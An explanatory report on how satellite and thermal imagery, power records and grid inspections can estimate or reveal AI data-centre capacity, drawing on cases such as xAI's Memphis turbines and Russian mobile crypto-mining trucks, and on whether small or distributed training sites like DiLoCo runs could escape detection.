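| Colossus 2 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,180 |
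| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e | 1,210 |

By these estimates, New Carlisle has about a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute. The ratio of compute to power can also change at a single site. Epoch AI puts Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, at 237 MW and 199,000 H100e, and expects it to reach 395 MW and 904,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2028. Compute per megawatt would nearly triple, presumably because Google would install newer chips. An analyst who counted only the additional cooling would miss most of the growth in compute.

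### How accurate are the estimates?

The Omaha site also provided one of the best checks on the cooling model. Analysts counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the cooling water flow, which implies about 212 MW by the standard industry conversion.

Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity at only two sites, and its estimates for both were nearly perfect. Elsewhere it compared the model's results with less direct figures, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, and the results were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. It believes that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so for an estimate of 100 MW, the true figure would usually be between about 71 and 140 MW. But the largest error was greater before Epoch AI adjusted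 the model, partly to fit these same reference figures, so the model would probably be somewhat less accurate on new sites.

In theory, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. Misidentifying the equipment can lead to even larger errors. When Epoch AI analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. A smaller error might have gone unnoticed. The model also does not cover Amazon's standard halls, which have no obvious cooling fans outside, although one hall can house tens of thousands of Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

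Other evidence helps narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power per building, based on company reports, the cooling equipment and the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Permits for backup generators can also indicate a site's power, but some of the largest sites have far less backup than they would need to run at full capacity.

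According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from them. The Federation accepts that optical images cannot show chips, but argues that analysts can use them to verify construction and visible equipment and to make broad estimates of capacity.

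Epoch AI's results reasonably answer Heim and Pilz's doubts about estimating power, since an estimate within a factor of 1.4 can distinguish a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one. Their doubts about identifying chips remain justified, because Epoch AI infers the chips mainly from sales and ownership. If an owner had bought chips secretly, the estimate would be wrong even if the analysts had counted every fan correctly.

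### Construction at Ajman

An analyst can check whether a company has built what it announced without knowing which chips it uses. In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers announced a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's announcements with images from May 2024 to November 2025.

| Khazna's announcement | What the images show |
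|---|---|
| October 15, 2024: construction has begun | October 14, 2024: the outline of the site and disturbed ground |
| October 2024: in operation by the third quarter of 2025 | August 22, 2025: bare foundation in the easternmost part of the hall |
| April 21, 2025: steel structures complete | April 3, 2025: foundations unfinished; August 22, 2025: steel perhaps nearly complete |
| April 2025: first phase due in December 2026 | November 13, 2025: roof well advanced |

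A free image with 10-meter pixels was enough to confirm the start of construction, because clearing a large site changes the ground over hundreds of meters. Checking the claim about the steel required sharper images. The August image is stronger evidence than the April 3 image, which was taken 18 days before the press release. In August, the steel still looked incomplete four months after Khazna had called it finished.

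The Federation concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." It suggests that the company was too optimistic or wanted to appear ahead of schedule, but the images cannot show which. The first announced opening date was ambitious, since Khazna had promised to finish in 15 months and data centers typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Its revised date of December 2026 fits both the industry norm and the progress in the images.

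Construction images may also show the foundations before the roof covers them. These can indicate where the rows of racks will stand, which an analyst can use to estimate capacity. But one of the earliest images of Ajman, from May 2024, shows only two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. Nobody could have recognized a future data center from that image, and Khazna had not yet announced one.

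Gaps between images also limit how precisely analysts can date progress. Epoch AI's record of the Omaha site starts with land clearing in November 2021 but includes only five high-resolution images up to May 2026. Free, coarser images fill some of the gaps for land clearing and roofs, but not for the installation of individual cooling units. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of data center growth, draws a straight line between two observations, but warns that images from June and November don't show what happened in August.

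### Colossus and its power supply

The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, made with the cooling method, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The federation considers this consistent with a published capacity of 300 MW, but this is a weak test of the method because any published figure in that range would also have been consistent. The 300 MW also equals the grid power the local utility planned to supply, and the site had its own gas turbines.

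The substations allowed a narrower estimate. In July 2024, the utility published a satellite image marking an existing 8 MW substation and the site of a future 150 MW one. Later images showed a third substation about as large as the second, so the Federation inferred that it could supply another 150 MW. This matched plans the utility had already announced in May 2025, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it. The inference would also have been much harder without the utility's label on the second substation.

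### Counting the turbines in Memphis

Images from aircraft and satellites played a large part in a legal dispute over the gas turbines at Colossus. xAI announced the data center in June 2024 and soon began installing turbines. In August, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal group, asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits and learned that there were none. In a letter that month, the group reported nearly 20 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 MW (Southern Environmental Law Center, 2024). In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

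An aerial photograph dated March 31, 2025, showed 35 turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* gave their combined capacity as 422 MW, almost as much as a gas-fired power plant in nearby Brownsville. The photograph did not show how many were running, but Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were.

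The legal group arranged a second flight later in April, which provided thermal images to check his claim against. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* reports that the images showed heat from 33 of the 35 turbines. This is strong evidence that far more than 15 were running at the time of the flight, because turbines do not stay hot long after they are turned off. But one flight does not show how many ran on an average day. The photographer used a handheld thermal camera in an airplane, according to Gillies in *Inside the reporting*, so the case is not evidence of what a thermal satellite could have detected.

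The images could not show whether xAI was breaking the law. Fortune (2025) reported that officials claimed an exemption for turbines that operate for up to 364 days, that the legal group said no such exemption existed, and that xAI said it was complying with all applicable laws. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and clearly violated them. The dates in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* do not support this, because xAI did not apply for a permit until January 2025 and the county granted it on July 2. In April, xAI had no permit limiting it to 15 turbines, and the dispute was over whether it could run any turbines without a permit.

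Ordinary satellite images were enough to track the removal of the turbines. In June 2025, the NAACP's *Elon Musk’s xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025) reported that new images showed some small turbines gone and three larger ones added. At least 24 turbines remained on July 1, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). An image from October 19 showed 12, below the permitted 15. Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway to Elon Musk's 1-gigawatt* reports the same number from equipment lists in legal disclosures.

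The images do not show why xAI removed the turbines, and there may have been two reasons. The legal group says xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the group threatened to sue in June. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* instead links the removal to a new substation that was already supplying 150 MW from the grid. It says about half of the operating turbines would keep running until a second substation opened in the fall.

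Evidence from air pollution was weaker. The Southern Environmental Law Center cites a TIME article about a study that used NASA data and found 3 percent more nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that gas turbines emit, after xAI arrived. A rise this small is hard to attribute to the turbines because the area also has an oil refinery, a steel mill and a gas-fired power plant.

### Turbines on trailers

xAI later put turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to power its second Memphis data center. Many stood on tractor trailers, and state regulators classified them as mobile units that needed no permit during a temporary period. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable turbines require permits, but the state said this did not change its decision.

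Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the plant later that month for *'A different set of rules'*. The images showed 15 of 27 turbines running. Reporters checked this interpretation with three experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency. The reporters also obtained records confirming that there were 27 turbines and showing that at least 18 had operated at some point since November. The counts of 15 and 18 are compatible because the drone recorded a single visit, while the records covered about three months.

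By spring, counts of the turbines no longer matched. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports that the groups suing xAI believed in April that there were 33, and that the state regulator later confirmed 46 temporary mobile ones. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. xAI may have added turbines between the counts, or the 59 may include some that the regulator did not class as temporary. Counts of movable equipment can be compared only if each has a date and a definition of what it includes.

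### Can thermal satellites show whether a site is running?

Counting fans gives a site's capacity, but Epoch AI says the sites it tracks typically use only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average because of maintenance and idle time. A newly finished site may use almost none. Thermal satellites could help detect when a data center starts work, since it begins to release heat even if its exterior stays the same.

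SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal images can reveal when a data center begins operating, often days or weeks before the public learns of it, and which parts of an electrical yard are carrying power. It also claims that monitoring can be continuous in any weather, although thick cloud blocks thermal infrared. When SatVu published these claims in January 2026, its first satellite had failed and its second was two months from launch.

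SatVu's main example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where computers run constantly to earn cryptocurrency. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that the image probably dates from 2023, although SatVu (2025) released it in December 2025 and said that it revealed "near-real-time activity." Payload confirms that it came from the satellite that failed in December 2023. The image shows which equipment was warm at a known site, but a similar pattern would not show which kind of computing was under way, because bitcoin machines and AI chips both turn nearly all their electricity into heat.

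A convincing test would use data centers with known starting dates, include some that were finished but idle, and ask analysts to tell them apart without knowing the answers. SatVu's article reports no such test. The independent evidence from Memphis and Southaven comes from aircraft and drones at close range, and it concerns gas turbines, whose exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the surrounding air and much hotter than the air a chiller releases. The turbine cases therefore do not establish that thermal satellites can tell a busy data center from an empty one, although the satellites may well be able to. The cases are even weaker evidence that satellites can measure how hard the chips are working.

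### How much AI computing is on the map?

The optical methods are designed for large sites. The Federation of American Scientists focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. At the ratios in the table above, 50 MW of IT power would supply about 40,000 to 60,000 H100e. Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

Satellite images help less with finding data centers than with measuring them. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news, social media and existing databases, and sometimes notices another site while examining a known one. Its coverage therefore depends on how much companies and governments publish as well as on satellites.

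The coverage of Epoch AI's database has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced it with 13 large American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI put that share at about 15 percent, a figure 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* also reported, so the database was still missing about 85 percent.

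The database has since expanded to 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The world total comes from a separate database of chip sales, and Epoch AI could not have used satellite images alone to estimate how much capacity it was missing.

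The missing compute is not necessarily secret, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Its database also consists mainly of American sites, and only three of the 86 on Globaia's chart are in China. For Chinese sites, analysts may also have fewer permits and utility records of the kind that helped them check their estimates in Omaha and Memphis.

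## What would small or mobile AI computing give away?

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so they need a power supply and cooling wherever they are. Putting them in trailers, or splitting a large data center into many small ones, only reduces how much each site needs. An observer has to judge whether these smaller power and cooling systems can still be distinguished from those of a sawmill or a cold-storage warehouse.

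### Power and heat per container

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. That is 1.2 kW per chip, which is about enough for the chip's share of its server but leaves almost nothing for cooling, since Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server can draw 10.2 kW. At this rate, a container with 1 MW for computing holds about 830 H100s, and 100,000 H100s would fill about 120 containers.

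The 1 MW per container figure is a round assumption, but real products come close. In November 2025, the American equipment maker Vertiv announced the MegaMod HDX, a factory-built module for AI servers. Its compact version holds up to 13 racks and supports up to 1.25 MW. If they held H100s, 96 of these modules would replace the 120 containers.

Newer chips reduce the number further. Epoch AI estimates about 1,200 H100e per megawatt of IT power for recent large sites such as Abilene, and forecasts about 2,290 for Google's Omaha site in 2028.

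| Chips | H100e per MW | H100e per 1.25 MW module | Modules for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 830 | 1,040 | 96 |
| As at recent large sites | 1,200 | 1,500 | 67 |
| As forecast for Omaha in 2028 | 2,290 | 2,860 | 35 |

Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued, compute equal to 5,000 H100s would need only 2.3 MW after two years and less than 0.6 MW after five. Progress so far appears slower in the table, where the step from H100s to the chips at recent large sites took about two years and raised compute per megawatt by less than half. Part of the difference may come from the unit, because H100e measures only 8-bit arithmetic speed and newer chips gain more in lower-precision arithmetic. Either way, power and heat become weaker signs of a given amount of compute every year.

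To remove 1 MW of heat from a full container with air that warms by 15 degrees Celsius, fans would have to move about 55 cubic meters per second, enough to replace all the air in a 40-foot container every second and a half. With liquid cooling, a single large chiller outside can remove 1 MW of heat. The chiller is about the size of a container, so a container of AI chips usually has a second unit of similar size nearby, with fans on top. It also usually has a power cable or a generator.

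### Containers already on the market

Data centers built into shipping containers are an ordinary commercial product. Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, showed one in 2006. Armada, an American company, now sells them for remote industrial and military sites. Crusoe, which once mined bitcoin in containers beside oil wells, sells modules built for AI.

An analyst looking at a solar-powered modular site would notice the power supply long before the computers. In June 2025, Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials announced a site in Nevada with 2,000 AI chips in modular housings, powered by solar panels and used car batteries that can store 63 megawatt-hours. Supplying even 1 MW around the clock from sunlight takes about 4 MW of panels, which cover roughly eight hectares, while a 40-foot container covers about 30 square meters.

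Most of these products can be moved but may stay in one place for years. A crew delivers the module by truck, sets it on a prepared surface and connects power, coolant and fiber. The growing market also makes false alarms more likely. If a country has 500 lawful modules and five secret ones, an analyst who identified every module correctly would still have a list in which about 99 percent of the entries were lawful.

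### Which signs shrink and which remain

The features that give away a large data center mostly come from its size. Five thousand H100s fit in 625 servers, or about 156 racks of four servers each. With aisles, the racks need perhaps 500 square meters, so an existing workshop could house them. The 6 MW supply they need is large for a workshop but normal for a mid-sized factory, and the site may have only a few transformers, whereas a hyperscale site has its own substation.

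| Sign | Large data center | A few containers, or a 6 MW hall | Ordinary places that share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Halls covering hectares | One yard or an existing hall | Depots, workshops |
| Power | Own substation, sometimes turbines | Transformers or generators | Sawmills, pumping stations |
| Heat | Long rows of chillers or towers | A few coolers | Cold stores, laundries |
| Network | Several high-capacity fiber routes | One or two links | Offices, phone masts |
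| Deliveries | Years of construction traffic | A few truckloads of servers | Almost any business |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that a 6 MW footprint is probably too small to reveal a secret data center. They write that cooling equipment might still distinguish AI chips from other computers, but some H100s are air-cooled, and they expect a state could hide the difference fairly easily. They also cite estimates that about 500 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW and that ordinary computing accounts for over 80 percent of the power data centers use. A small AI cluster could therefore sit inside a known data center, where its heat and power use would not stand out.

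Truck traffic is a weak sign of computing because a computing site, unlike a factory, has no bulky product to send out. The 625 servers together weigh about 80 tonnes, so a handful of trucks could deliver them, and afterward the site needs little more than spare parts. A site that runs on diesel is the exception. A generator burns about a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so 1 MW takes about 6,000 liters a day, or one 30,000-liter tanker every five days. For 120 containers at 1 MW each, that would be 24 tankers a day. Regular fuel deliveries to a yard with no obvious engines or vehicles to fill would be a much better clue than a single tanker, although building sites and quarries also burn diesel every day.

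The most distinctive feature of AI hardware may be that it runs day and night, because owners want to use such expensive chips constantly. A sawmill, by contrast, stops in the evening, and a school's heating follows the weather. Repeated thermal images from nights, weekends and holidays would rule out many innocent explanations, but not a cold store, a telephone exchange or an ordinary data center, which also run constantly.

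### What a thermal camera measures

A thermal camera measures surface temperature, but most of a computing site's heat leaves in moving air or water. Suppose the walls and roof of a 40-foot container, about 105 square meters, are ten degrees warmer than the air on a calm night. Each square meter then loses around 150 watts through radiation and contact with the air, or about 16 kilowatts in total. That is less than 2 percent of the 1 MW of heat produced inside.

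Roof temperature is therefore a poor guide to how much computing is under way. In a well-insulated container, 1 MW of chips could warm the roof less than a small heater would in an uninsulated steel box. Sunlight can also warm a dark roof by tens of degrees, while a bare metal roof looks colder than it is because it emits little thermal radiation and reflects the cold sky.

The air that carries the heat away is also hard to see. Satellites observe in wavelengths that pass through air almost unimpeded, so that they can see the ground. A plume of warm air therefore barely registers. Satellites can more easily detect the surfaces that the warm air or water touches, mainly the coils and fan openings of the coolers. These may be ten degrees or more above their surroundings and would fill a pixel or two of a sensor like HotSat's. In good conditions, such a satellite should be able to detect the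 warmth of a 1 MW cooler.

To estimate a cooler's heat output in megawatts from how warm it looks, an analyst would need to know the type of cooler, its fan speed, the air temperature and the wind. Faster fans can remove the same heat with a smaller rise in temperature, which makes the cooler look less warm. A single warm cooler at an unknown yard is about as likely to indicate frozen food storage as AI computing.

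### Two mining farms on wheels

There is no well-documented public case of a secret AI cluster on a truck. The closest evidence comes from illegal cryptocurrency mining, which often runs on stolen electricity. Russia has many cases because power is cheap there and the government has banned mining in some regions with power shortages.

In June 2025, the grid company Rosseti Siberia announced that its staff had found a truck with 95 mining machines in Buryatia, a region beside Lake Baikal. They were inspecting power lines in the Pribaikalsky district when they found an unauthorized connection to a 10-kilovolt line. The truck carried its own transformer, and two people drove off in another vehicle before the police arrived. Power companies say a typical mining machine draws 3.5 kilowatts, so the truck would have drawn about 330 kilowatts, the same as 280 H100s. Inspectors found the truck through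 its connection to the line, which they had reason to trace whether or not they suspected mining.

Russia's Interior Ministry later described a very similar truck. On January 12, 2026, the ministry's spokeswoman, Irina Volk, announced the arrest of five people in Buryatia, according to Mail.ru's *Ездила вдоль ЛЭП*. Kommersant's *В Бурятии пресекли работу мобильной криптофермы в кузове грузовика* reports that the truck carried about 100 machines and moved along power lines, connecting in different places. RBC's *В Бурятии пресекли деятельность мобильной криптофермы* adds that three local men had set up the farm and hired two others to drive and connect it. All three articles repeat one official statement, so they do not confirm one another, and none makes clear whether this was the truck from June.

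The ministry put the damage from a few days of work at 3 million rubles, but the truck would have needed roughly 50 to 100 days to use that much electricity. This estimate assumes that a hundred machines use about 8,400 kilowatt-hours a day, and that each kilowatt-hour is worth between 3.6 and 6.8 rubles, as the authorities valued stolen electricity in other Russian cases. Either the truck ran much longer than the ministry indicated, or the sum includes something besides electricity. A truck that runs for three months offers far more chances to find it than one that runs for three days.

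The other well-known case is a Gazelle van in Dagestan, in the North Caucasus. Magomedshapi Shapiev, the acting director of the local power company Dagenergo, said in autumn 2025 that his staff had spent three months looking for it. They found it using a drone with a thermal camera. His account reached English readers through two Russian outlets and CryptoRank's *Russia authorities deploy thermal vision drones in campaign against illegal crypto farms*. The van held 72 machines and belonged to a man from the village of Tashkapur. The authorities had seized a similar farm from him the year before.

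The drone had advantages that a satellite would lack. Its operators could fly close and choose the hour, and the power company probably knew roughly where to look because it knew the owner. The van also drew its power through a meter, which had recorded 152,000 kilowatt-hours. That is enough to run 72 machines constantly for 25 days. If they ran for the whole three months, the meter failed to record over 70 percent of the electricity, which would support the engineers' suspicion that someone had tampered with it.

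A thermal satellite might have recorded the van too, since the roof would fill about half of a HotSat pixel. But Dagestan covers about 50,000 square kilometers, or more than 3,000 HotSat-1 scenes, and any van whose engine had recently stopped would also be warm. A drone pilot who sees a warm van at midnight can return four hours later to check whether it has cooled, as it would if the heat came from the engine.

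ForkLog's *Mining farm found in an old truck in the Novosibirsk region* describes a third vehicle, parked at a timber-processing plant, that could move between transformer substations. The power company's employees also discovered the illegal connections in this case. An old truck at a timber yard would not have attracted attention in a satellite image.

### How power companies find the others

Most illegal crypto-mining farms that are discovered are stationary. In 2026, Dagenergo inspected the village of Maidanskoye after a substation overheated and found 140 machines drawing about 490 kilowatts, according to Kommersant's *В Дагестане обнаружили незаконную майнинг-ферму на 140 устройств*. Dagenergo asks residents to report constant noise, strong heat and many fans. In the settlement of Shamilkala, 21 machines in a storage wagon drew only 74 kilowatts but caused outages and voltage swings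 in neighboring homes (the machine count is from Kommersant's *В Дагестане обнаружили майнинг-ферму с 21 устройством*).

These loads are tiny by AI standards. Kommersant's *В Дагестане с начала года выявили 61 факт нелегального майнинга* (2026) reports that the regional grid company found 81 farms and seized more than 700 machines in the first eight months of 2026. That is about nine machines per farm, or 30 kilowatts, less than a third of what one rack of recent Nvidia chips draws. Ground methods can therefore find computing far too small for optical satellites to recognize. They succeed partly because village networks are weak. The same 30 kilowatts would go unnoticed in an industrial district, and 6 megawatts might too if the site had a proper contract for that much power.

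A larger farm in the Leningrad region drew its power from a host that normally uses a lot of it. The farm stood on the grounds of two railway stations, and investigators say railway officials gave the miners access to substations that feed electric trains. RBC puts the stolen electricity at more than 80 million kilowatt-hours, which a 9 MW load would take a year to use. Scher and Thiergart's cluster of 5,000 H100s would need less than 9 MW. Near Krasnoyarsk, 150 machines in a hangar on an industrial site ran on underreported power for about half a year before the grid company noticed (Vesti's *Ущерб от работы нелегальной криптофермы под Красноярском превысил 18 млн рублей*). Remote places do not guarantee secrecy either. In July 2026, police near Irkutsk seized a farm that was connected to a power-line pole in a forest (RIA Novosti's *В лесу под Иркутском нашли майнинговую ферму*, 2026).

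Cutting the network link can also reveal miners. In one area of Dagestan, power engineers had internet providers briefly cut the connection while they measured the load. Digital Watch's *Russian power firms find new way to spot illegal crypto miners* reports that this exposed about 900 machines using 3.2 MW, in a place with fewer than 900 families. The test works because mining machines stop without a steady supply of new work from outside. It measures the whole area at once, including farms that nobody suspected. A self-contained AI cluster can keep training without an outside connection, so its load might not fall at all. Clusters training one model together over the network would stall sooner or later.

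The number of mining farms discovered is a poor measure of how much mining goes on. Power companies found 128 farms in the North Caucasus in 2025, nearly three times as many as the year before (Kommersant's *Энергетики Дагестана выявили подпольный майнинг на 20 устройств*). Yet in Dagestan, which accounts for about half of the region's farms, the estimated damage to the grid fell from 358 million rubles in 2024 to 108 million in 2025. A security official at the grid company explained that it had found most of the large farms by the end of 2024. More inspections of smaller farms could raise the number of discoveries even as the total amount of mining fell, just as more frequent imaging of Iraq produced more sightings of trucks.

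Discoveries also cluster where inspectors have succeeded before. Police and power companies repeatedly found farms of 20 to 140 machines in Maidanskoye between 2024 and 2026. Kommersant's *Криптопромышленность* calls the surrounding district a kind of epicenter of illegal mining. It may well be one, but inspectors also visit districts with a bad reputation more often.

### What stayed hidden in China

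All of these farms were caught. China, which banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, gives a rough idea of what can escape detection. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where bitcoin is mined by using the internet addresses of machines that connect to several mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings. By its estimate, China's share of the world's mining power was 44 percent in May 2021, fell to zero in July and August, rose to 22 percent in September, and was still 21 percent in January 2022.

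That share amounted to very roughly 2 gigawatts, assuming machines of average efficiency for the time, which is about what 330 clusters of 5,000 H100s would draw. Cambridge concluded that many miners had continued in secret, because it thought they were more likely to have disguised their location during the summer than the country's mining was to have stopped and restarted within a few months. The figures are uncertain because internet addresses can mislead and the participating pools covered only part of the world's miners.

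The data are strong evidence that a lot of computing continued despite a national ban, but weaker evidence that the Chinese state could not find it, because local officials may have known about some farms and tolerated them or been slow to act. The figures come from network data, so they do not show how well satellites would have detected the farms. They do suggest that gigawatts of dispersed computing can keep running even when a government has full access to its own territory and power companies.

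### How far mining resembles AI

Bitcoin machines and AI chips look much alike to a heat sensor, but they differ in most other respects. The chips in a bitcoin machine can do only one kind of calculation, so they could not train a model. Each machine works almost independently and exchanges little data, while AI chips in training constantly exchange results over fast links. A miner who moves or unplugs a mining farm loses only the income from the hours it stands idle.

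The value of the equipment differs even more. A mining machine costs a few thousand dollars, so the 95 in the Buryatia truck may have been worth a few hundred thousand. At around $30,000 per chip, the 830 H100s in a 1 MW container would cost about $25 million. Anyone who can afford that can also pay for electricity, so there would probably be no illegal connection like the one that exposed the Buryatia truck. A state could also tell its power company not to ask questions.

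On the other hand, AI clusters should be easier to trace before they start running, because a few companies supply most advanced AI chips, whereas any workshop can order mining machines from a range of sellers. A failed computer is also harder to replace in a training run that depends on all its machines than in a mining farm.

Even seeing the machines may not reveal what they were used for. In 2021, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it had found the country's largest underground cryptocurrency farm, with almost 5,000 computers in a former power company warehouse in Vinnytsia. Its photographs showed racks of PlayStation consoles, which are poor at mining. The Ukrainian newspaper Delo soon reported that the consoles were probably being used to collect valuable items in a football video game.

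The cost of AI hardware also makes constant movement unlikely. A $25 million container of AI chips that spent two days a week being moved and reconnected would waste more than a quarter of the investment, and vibration on the road could damage the hardware. A mobile AI site would therefore probably stay in one place for weeks or months, much longer than a Scud launcher did. Analysts would have time to take many images of it, most of which would show a container, a cooler and a cable.

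## Can many small sites do the work of one large data center?

A single container or a 6 MW hall holds too few chips to train one of the largest AI models in a reasonable time. A project could link many such sites to train one model, a method known as distributed training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how large companies can spread a training run over several of their own data centers and how communities can pool computers over the internet. A covert project would have one owner, as the companies' projects do, but its sites would be small, like the communities'. Its success would depend mainly on how much data the sites had to exchange.

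### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each parameter needs. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

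A gradient has one number for every parameter, so each exchange is about as large as the model. Chips inside a data center also pass intermediate results to one another, and they update each other multiple times per second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Groups of chips in different places need only one exchange per step, but even that is far too much for a home connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that for a model like DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, one exchange would take about eight days at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps). The 235,000 exchanges in a full run would take about 5,000 years.

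A rich company could keep the ordinary training method and connect its sites with better cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. The sites would process a batch in about five seconds and have a quarter of a second to exchange gradients. A signal would cross the whole network in 24 milliseconds, so the main difficulty is capacity rather than distance. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, each link would have to carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times as much as a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI still estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of constructing the data centers, and would lengthen training by at most 5 percent.

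This is only a design, although Nvidia has tested a similar approach with a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. It would also do little for secrecy, because each of the 23 sites would have at least 300 MW of power, about as much as the first Colossus data center, and would be just as easy to see.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Smaller sites with ordinary connections need a method that exchanges less data. The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication," which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes the procedure, which has five steps:

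1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each site trains on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site m calculates how far its parameters have moved: Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m.
4. The M sites average their changes: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. Every site applies this average to θ_old as if it were a gradient, which gives θ_new, and starts again from there.

Suppose two sites start with a parameter at 10. After H steps, it is 8 at one site and 9 at the other. The average decrease is 1.5, so the simplest update gives 8.5. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, the new value might be 8.2 instead. According to the Google team, momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

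The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training. But Epoch AI reports that the original experiments used up to 500 local steps per exchange with only a slight reduction in performance.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, an update uses 16 bits for each one, and a training step takes ten seconds. One full update is then 200 gigabytes (GB).

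| Exchange | Each site sends per hour | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 72,000 GB | 160 Gbps |
| Every 100 steps | 720 GB | 1.6 Gbps |
| Every 500 steps | 144 GB | 0.32 Gbps |
| Every 500 steps, with 4-bit numbers | 36 GB | 0.08 Gbps |

The averages don't show that sites send their data in bursts. With 500 steps between exchanges, a site sends nothing for 83 minutes and then has to send 200 GB at once. On a 1 Gbps line this takes 27 minutes, while the chips sit idle.

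Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, deals with this problem. Clark explains in *Import AI 398* that it exchanges one part of the model at a time, lets the sites keep training while data is in transit, and sends 4-bit numbers. The researchers found no sign that the lower precision harmed the models. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters this way, but their results for 10 and 100 billion parameters come from simulations.

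### Models trained in several places

In 2024, the American startup Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet. The participants exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a model with 72 billion parameters in what they call the largest run of this kind so far. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States.

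| Run | Parameters | Participants | Connection | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14, with 112 H100s in total | Internet | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once, most with 8 Nvidia B200s | 500 Mbps down, 110 Mbps up | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Google | 12 billion | 4 regions | 2–5 Gbps | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |

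Covenant-72B compressed its updates much more than INTELLECT-1 did. In every block of 4,096 parameters, each participant sent only the 64 largest changes, as 2-bit numbers, and kept the rest to add to later updates. This made each update 146 times smaller. The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then, according to Lidin and colleagues, exchanged updates in an average of 70 seconds.

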